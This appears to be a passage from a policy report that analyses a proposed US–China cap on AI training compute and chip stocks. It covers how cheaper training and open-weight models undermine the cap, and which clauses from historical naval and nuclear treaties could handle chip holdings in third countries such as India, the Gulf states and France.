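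The number of possible violators also grows as training gets cheaper. At 40% of peak speed, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s, which cost about $100 million at the 2025 price. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 320 chips, which cost $10 million. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Combined with even the slowest rate in the table, this cuts the hardware cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year.

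To keep the capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower their limit every year and monitor ever smaller clusters. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the 16-chip cluster threshold in MIRI's draft would have to drop to a single H100 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and doubt that anyone could monitor them.

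Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of enforcement would fail first as training requires fewer chips. They think governments could still track new chips from the factory and monitor the chips in declared sites, at a higher cost, but that finding hidden sites would become impractical much earlier. A project that needs 10,000 chips today, enough to stand out on satellite images, would need only 1,000 after about two years if the requirement fell threefold each year.

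A cap on chip stocks stays useful for longer if the parties mainly want to keep a lead over outsiders. If other countries have a quarter as many chips as the United States, they still have a quarter of its effective compute after algorithms improve, provided that both use the improvements.

### What published weights add

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with enough chips can run it or train it further.

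Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of pre-training it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly ten times what MIRI's draft would allow, and any government or company can now download it. Further training is also cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that a wide range of actors, including some with few resources, could improve general-purpose models after pre-training. Users can also remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

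Running the model still takes chips, but often not many. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before. It also lists a more worrying result from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A cap only on future training would not restrict models like GLM-5.3 that have already been released.

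### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, and counted the time since. The average gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. A similar comparison for January 2023 to October 2025 gave three months. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their best closed models.

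*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and by 4 to 6 months on public tests. It also finds that the gap has grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The difference between private and public results may come partly from companies that host open models badly, but open developers probably also train more closely to the public tests. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a smaller gap, with GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched on the Artificial Analysis index.

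The newest results are mostly about hacking. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, while earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber work at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue, tasks that nobody used R1 for.

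So any country with enough chips to run open-weight models can have ones roughly four to ten months behind the best, much sooner than the "couple of years" MIRI gives for the next closest developer. But it would not be able to build the next model.

### Who would be bound

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the two countries that would sign the cap.

| Developer | Country | An open-weight model and its estimated training FLOP | Bound by a US–China cap? |
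|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-235B, 4.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-4.7, 4.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b, 4.9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Google | United States | Gemma 2 9B, 4.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Llama 2-70B, 8.1 × 10^23 | Yes |
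| Mistral | France | Mixtral 8x22B, 2.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon-40B, 2.4 × 10^23 | No |
| LG | South Korea | EXAONE 4.0, no estimate | No |

The FLOP figures come from Epoch AI, and the one for Mixtral is speculative. On Epoch's index, Mixtral scored 121 and Falcon-40B 104, while Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. The comparison is unfair to Mistral and the Emirati institute, because their models in the table date from 2023 and 2024 and both have released stronger ones since. Even so, the Chinese developers are clearly ahead. A very small version of LG's EXAONE 4.0 was among the most compute-efficient models at its capability level in the MIRI researcher's data.

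A cap on training runs would therefore cut off most of the supply of strong new open models, along with the closed models that others learn from. Other countries with compute would keep whatever Chinese and American developers had already published. Those developers would have a reason to publish one last generation before the cap took effect, and a limit on training would not stop them. Mistral or LG could then continue training a Chinese model instead of starting from scratch.

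A cap on chip stocks would reduce the supply of open-weight models much less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run would take 10,000 H100s about four weeks at 40% of peak speed, and either country could spare that many chips under almost any cap.

### MIRI's answer

MIRI's draft would restrict research on AI algorithms to keep the compute needed for training from falling. It would also restrict any research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft's definition of frontier methods covers model architectures, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data, but not techniques such as prompting, which leave a model's parameters unchanged. Approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on a whitelist.

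Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size could undermine a limit with little warning. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute from the start.

The draft also applies its 10^23 FLOP limit on further training to models made before the agreement. That limit is about 1% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so members of the agreement couldn't use published weights as the starting point for a much larger training run, though they could still run the published models. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model were dangerous merely to run, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. For a published model, those measures would have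 to apply to everyone with a copy and enough chips to run it.

They admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". The agreement as a whole would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers. On the other hand, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a good deal. The draft also leaves room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Nobody has measured how much such a ban would slow the decline in training costs, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that to future work.

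A research ban that bound only the United States and China could raise the floor on their compute cuts. India has about one chip for every 45 in the United States. If American algorithms stood still while India's improved threefold a year, and each threefold improvement counted as three times the chips, India would have the equivalent of a third of American compute in about two and a half years without buying any chips. A third was the stopping ratio in the earlier examples. India almost certainly couldn't keep up that pace alone, because so much of the research happens in the two countries that would have stopped. Countries outside the ban might manage part of it by working together. MIRI wants the ban to be worldwide.

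### Whether frontier systems still need more compute

One reply, for which there is good evidence, is that the best systems still take far more compute than almost any holder outside the US and China can gather. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute improved language models more than better algorithms did between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about four years to do that much computation.

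Algorithms may also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that in very small training runs, of around 10^15 FLOP, the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with an older design. The savings grew steeply in larger runs. If that holds generally, a compute cap would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers couldn't use ideas that only help in large runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach modern models. Compute holders in other countries also aren't small on this scale, since a hundred H100s could finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in a month.

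The reply is much weaker when someone else has already reached the capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 on Epoch's index about six months after Grok's release, using roughly one-ninetieth of the estimated compute. The same 10,000 chips could train it in 17 days. Being first is still expensive, and the widening gap on private tests suggests that companies with the most chips can stay ahead for a while, but an outsider that only wants last year's capabilities doesn't need to match them.

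A cap would also limit how much compute outsiders need to match the frontier. Many could already match a frontier held at 10^24 FLOP, though very few could exceed the loosest proposed limit, 10^27. Even at that limit, the advantage over outsiders would shrink as training became more efficient. A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP now would need 10^24 after a little over six years if the compute required falls threefold a year, or after two and a half years if it falls 16-fold a year.

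## Treaty clauses that could deal with third holders

A US–China compute cap could specify what happens when other countries' stocks grow. Diplomats have tried several kinds of clause for this since 1922, mostly in naval and nuclear treaties. Each could work for compute to some degree, but each also gives somebody a reason to evade or exploit it, and chip stocks grow much faster than battle fleets did.

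### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total battleship and battlecruiser tonnage of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy to the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, because the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships. The treaty left out no important third holder, since France and Italy joined, each with a limit of 35% of the American total.

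A compute version of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty would fix each signatory's stock as a share of the largest one. At today's holdings, China would get about 14% of the American figure and India about 2%. Japan accepted 60% in the naval treaty, but many Japanese officers and politicians resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later. China would be unlikely to accept a much lower ratio permanently.

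The same five powers met in London in 1930 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France wanted a security guarantee before it would accept low numbers, Italy demanded equality with France, and neither agreed to the new limits. Part III of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* therefore limited only the other three, allowing the United States about 526,000 tons of these ships, the British Commonwealth 542,000 and Japan 367,000.

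Article 21 dealt with the countries outside Part III. If a party thought new construction by one of them "materially affected" its security, it could tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed and why, then build it without waiting or getting their consent. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same kinds of ship.

A compute treaty could let a party raise its stock by an amount it announces if new chips in an uncapped country threaten its security, and let the other party then raise its own in proportion. Such a clause wouldn't tie the size of the increase to the size of the threat, so if India added 100,000 H100-equivalents, Washington could respond with 10 million. The clause is easy to agree on because each party trusts its own judgment, but the cap would limit the parties only as much as the less committed one wanted.

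### The escalator clause of 1936

Japan left the next naval conference, and only the United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in March 1936. They dropped limits on total tonnage and limited the size of each ship, capping battleships at 35,000 tons. This is closer to a cap on the size of each chip cluster than to a cap on a country's total chip stock.

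The treaty had two ways to raise its limits, one of them automatic. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The United States then put 16-inch guns on its new battleships, while Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered.

The other way was the escalator clause in Article 25, which worked in steps:

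1. A country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits.
2. Any party could notify the others of the exact departure it wanted and its reasons.
3. The parties consulted, with the aim of keeping departures as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, each party was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

Japan began building the battleship Yamato in secret in November 1937. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan to assure them that it was keeping to 35,000 tons, and Japan declined. They invoked the clause at the end of March and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons at the end of June. The clause worked as its drafters intended, because the parties answered a non-party's building with a limited increase and kept the treaty. But they had greatly underestimated Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

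A compute version of the clause would apply when a non-party ran a cluster above the cap. If the cap were the 10,000 H100s that Miotti and colleagues propose, one large Saudi or French project would trigger it. Three months of consultation made sense for battleships, which took about four years to build, but a country whose compute doubles every year adds 19% in three months.

### A compute cap that rises automatically

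An automatic rule avoids both the arbitrary increases allowed in 1930 and the consultations required in 1936. The example below and its numbers are invented, except for the estimates of current stocks.

Suppose the United States and China each accept a cap of 4 million H100-equivalents, roughly what China has now. If the largest third holder has more than 1 million, the cap rises to four times that holder's total, so the holder has no more than a quarter of the cap.

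If India were the largest third holder, with about 640,000 H100-equivalents, and its stock doubled every year, it would pass 1 million in about eight months and the cap would begin to rise. The last column shows a weaker rule, under which the cap rises by one chip for each chip the third holder has above 1 million.

| Time after signing | Largest third holder (millions) | Cap that keeps it at a quarter (millions) | Cap that rises one for one (millions) |
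|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 2.6 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 years | 5.1 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| 3½ years | 7.2 | 29 | 10.2 |

Under the stronger rule, the cap would return to today's American stock in three and a half years, and China could then hold seven times as much as it does now. The weaker rule would limit both countries for far longer, but by the third year the largest third holder would have 63% of the cap. A government that wants to keep a ratio over that holder would reject the weaker rule, while one satisfied with a fixed lead of 3 million chips might accept it.

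The stronger rule also gives both parties a reason to help the third holder grow. Above the trigger, each extra chip in India lets the United States and China add four each. Suppose an American cloud company opened a site with a million H100-equivalents in the country with the largest third holding. If the cap counted chips by location, the American cap would rise by 4 million and the company would still run the million abroad. China could do the same with Huawei chips in Pakistan if Pakistan's stock became the largest third holding. Counting only chips that neither party's firms own would prevent this, but either party could still raise its cap by selling chips to a friendly government.

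The two parties would also have a reason to keep the largest third holder out of the agreement. If India joined when it had 2.6 million H100-equivalents and the next largest holder had 1 million, the cap would fall from about 10 million to 4 million. Each party might then have to scrap about 6 million H100-equivalents. A rule that never lowered the cap would remove this problem, but the parties would give up the deeper cut.

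A third holder just below the trigger would gain leverage, since it could threaten to buy more unless the parties paid it to stop. If it crossed the trigger, the parties' allowance would rise, and as long as they used the increase, it could not exceed a quarter of the cap without hidden chips. A group of friendly countries could avoid the trigger altogether. Five countries with 900,000 each would together hold 4.5 million, more than either party, without any of them passing a quarter of the cap.

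### Measuring the largest third holder

This rule requires an estimate of the chips held by a country that has not agreed to report them. Non-parties would want the estimate to be low, and a party that wanted more chips would want it to be high. The rule would also magnify any error. If inspectors estimated that a holder had 2 million chips when it really had 1.6 million, each party could add 1.6 million more chips than it should.

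The rule would have to specify whether planned chips count. The 1936 clause covered even ships that a non-party had authorised but not yet built, which gave the parties time to respond. If a compute clause did the same, the planned Abu Dhabi campus alone would raise each cap to 80 million H100-equivalents, twice the world's present stock. Counting only installed chips would avoid this, but the parties would have less warning of a new rival.

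The count would also have to be recent. Scher and colleagues would require members to register their clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. If a country's stock doubles every year, a 90-day-old count misses about 16% of the current stock. If the stock grows as fast as the world total has recently, the count misses about a quarter.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could count them in data centres and leave cameras behind, which needs no new technology but does need the owner's permission. Alternatively, the chip could respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response would limit how far it could be from that server. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses, so this method needs better security than current chips have. For a non-party, the manufacturer's sales records are probably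 the most promising source of information, though like customs records they don't track a chip that later moves.

### One ceiling for a country and its allies

The 1930 treaty set a single tonnage figure for the British Commonwealth, which included Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and India. This kept Britain from moving ships to Australia to make room for new ones at home. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a similar combined total for the submarines of the United States and its NATO allies, but Washington refused.

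A joint compute ceiling, with one total for each side, would address Beijing's worry that Europe and Japan might side with the United States. It would also cover the data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which Washington would want counted in China's total. Neither side would then need extra chips to allow for those held by the other's partners.

Suppose a treaty set a single ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents for the United States and its allies, and the allies held 4 million, leaving 6 million for the United States. If the allies doubled their stock within a year, the United States could keep only 2 million, so Washington would have to stop them from growing or scrap some of its own chips. The Commonwealth figure worked because its members were in the treaty, and the British king ratified it separately on behalf of each dominion. France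 never let Washington bargain over its nuclear weapons, and it would probably object to a ceiling that counted its data centres as part of an American allowance.

Governments would also have to agree on which countries count as allies. Japan is an easy case, but the United Arab Emirates and India are harder. The Emirates host American companies, and India buys American chips but has no alliance with the United States. Any list would assign such countries to a side, which many of them have tried to avoid.

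### Bans on evasion through other countries

Parties can also evade a limit by moving arms abroad or making them there. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* forbade parties to sell or give warships to foreign navies. It also barred their shipyards from building oversized ships for foreign customers and required parties to report every foreign order for a warship.

New START had a stricter rule that barred each party from basing its strategic weapons outside its own territory, according to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A similar rule for compute would stop American and Chinese companies from keeping capped chips in third countries. American firms may own a third of the compute in third countries, or about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Under a domestic cap of 4 million, they would struggle to bring these chips home. If they sold them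 to local buyers instead, the clause would turn chips that Washington partly controls into true third-country holdings.

The exemption for existing cooperation, which let the United States keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain, would leave a larger gap in a compute treaty. If a compute cap had the same exemption, governments and cloud companies would sign long contracts before the treaty was signed. The contracts for the Abu Dhabi campus could then bring 20 million H100-equivalents to a country outside the cap. A better clause would list each exempt contract, the number of chips it covers and a final delivery date.

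Research can also move to other countries, as chips can. MIRI's draft treaty forbids members to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited AI research anywhere. A company that sent researchers to a laboratory in Riyadh to do such research would break this rule even if it sent no hardware.

### Waiting until enough states join

A treaty can protect its first signatories by taking effect only when enough others have joined. The 1930 naval treaty's limits on smaller ships took effect once the three willing powers had ratified, and Article 24 left the date and terms for France and Italy to a later agreement. The 1936 naval treaty could take effect only after all its signatories had ratified, and the last did so in July 1937, almost seven months after the planned start. In case of such a delay, they had agreed to exchange information about new ships in the meantime, and to consult if another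 country's shipbuilding made the treaty unwise.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because all 44 states it names must ratify it first, and thirty years later some of them, including the United States and China, still haven't.

A compute treaty could take effect once countries holding a set share of world compute have joined, instead of requiring a list of named countries to join. The United States and China hold about 82%. With a 90% threshold, third countries holding 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points, or 44% of all third-country compute, would also have to join. With a 95% threshold, third countries holding 72% of it would have to join. Any group of countries holding more than 10% of world compute could block the first treaty by staying out, and a group holding more than 5% could block the second.

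Shares of compute would shift while everyone waited for the threshold to be met. A government could even buy chips to become one of the states whose signature matters. The United States and China could reduce the damage by freezing their stocks and exchanging data at once, then beginning the cuts when the threshold was met. They would still lose ground during the freeze to any third holder that kept buying chips, which would put pressure on them to lower the threshold or give up.

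### The right to leave

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. New START required three months' notice and a statement of the events. A large build-up by a third country would presumably qualify, so withdrawal works as a last-resort escalator clause. It needs no formula or measurement, but it ends the whole agreement, whereas an escalator clause raises one limit.

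Scher and colleagues' draft makes leaving much harder. A party must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must either place its clusters and chip factories under control approved by the Executive Council or destroy them. If it then worked towards superintelligence, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military action. This is a sensible rule against a member that wants to cheat, but it doesn't help a member that fears an outsider, because that member would lose the chips it wanted for protection. The draft instead relies on members staying in and acting together against the outsider.

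Scher and colleagues mention further options for governments worried about withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips. New chips could need periodic approval from several countries to keep working. Or the two powers could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if a party left. This last option would give some third holders physical control of a large amount of compute, so the hosts would have to be countries that both sides trusted and that had accepted limits of their own. New START took the opposite approach and banned basing weapons abroad.

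### MIRI's stages, and a pause at a set ratio

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario with six stages from the present to their full agreement. In the first, the United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and start tracking chips. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange yearly confidential reports on data-centre locations and capacity, and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries begin to report their own data centres voluntarily.

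The two governments negotiate the limits and test inspections in the third stage, and put the full agreement into force in the fourth. The fifth and sixth stages are for working out how to make superintelligence safe and then building it. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one item from the second stage, but the other items in that stage, including the exchange of data-centre figures, have no counterpart yet.

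The stages cover when other countries might take part, but not what happens if they stay out. Under a pause clause, the two parties would cut in steps, stop whenever the compute held by countries outside the agreement reached a set fraction of the cap, and resume when enough of those countries had joined.

If the pause ratio were one-third and all third countries were counted together, with 7.2 million H100-equivalents, the cuts would pause when the cap reached 21.6 million. Compute held by countries that joined would no longer count, so each million they held would lower the pause level by 3 million. If countries with 4 million joined, the cap could fall to 9.6 million. Unlike the escalator, this clause gives both parties a reason to recruit other countries.

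The pause has two weak points. Countries that stayed out would keep growing during it, and if the remaining 3.2 million doubled in a year, the pause level would be back at 19.2 million. And with a joining ratio of one-half, third countries would be waiting for a cap of 14.4 million that the parties would never reach. Advance signatures could solve the second problem. Third countries would sign at the start, with limits that took effect on the day the cap fell to 14.4 million. Washington and Beijing would then know which limits the next cut would bring, and no third country would have to limit itself before the large holders had cut.

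Washington may ask for a pause clause in any case. According to ORF Middle East, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that the United States could talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead". The think tank points out that a lead can shrink, and that cooperation that depends on it would change too.

### What middle powers might want in return

Nobody has yet asked India, the Gulf states or France to join a compute cap, so the evidence about their terms is indirect. It suggests they would want access to chips and models, a say in the rules, and protection.

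Access to American chips seems to matter most to third holders. Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East argue that India, the Gulf states and several South-East Asian countries had shaped their AI plans around American export controls, and made concessions because they expected better access than China. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Washington reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten large Chinese companies. Yadav and Heyes think the countries that made concessions may now reasonably ask what they got in return. In November the US tightened its rules again. A government that had watched both changes would want the treaty itself to promise access and specify quantities.

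The quantities needn't be large by American standards. If the United States and China were each capped at 4 million H100-equivalents and reserved a tenth for countries that limited their own stocks, the combined reserve would be 800,000, more than India's estimated total. But a cautious government would rather have the chips on its own soil, under inspection, which MIRI's draft allows for member countries. MIRI's second stage also includes shared computing resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without building complete programmes of their own.

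Third holders would find it harder to get a vote. The draft gives control to an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and can admit others. The Council decides by consensus, and each of its members can veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Treaty members outside the Council could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them and change the treaty for everyone. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so a French company could train a medium-sized model in France only if both agreed.

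The Council can invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. India would probably find this inadequate. It has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because the treaty allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the membership open to negotiation. They expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states to join only if the agreement serves their interests.

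Each new seat would make the rules harder to relax, because one more government could block a higher limit. It would also make them harder to enforce, since the Council must agree on every surprise inspection of a suspicious site. Letting new members vote on the limits but not on inspections could avoid the second problem.

In 1930 France wanted security commitments in return for accepting naval limits, but neither Britain nor the United States would give them. Scher and colleagues also list security among the benefits that could attract members, without saying what form it would take. It might mean a firmer American defence commitment for Japan or South Korea, or help protecting a Gulf state's data centres from attacks like the Iranian drone strikes in March. Such promises would be a greater burden on Washington than supplying chips, and Beijing might see a new American guarantee in Asia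 as a reason to reject the deal.

Middle powers could also decline and build together. Yadav and Heyes describe a possible "third pole" in AI, in which India and the Gulf states combine infrastructure, skilled people and technical standards. They think its prospects depend on whether the partners can organise it before Washington and Beijing reach a settlement. India's present stock plus the first licensed purchases by Humain and G42 would total roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at most. That is small, but it would be close to the trigger in the automatic clause above if the parties counted the group as one holder.
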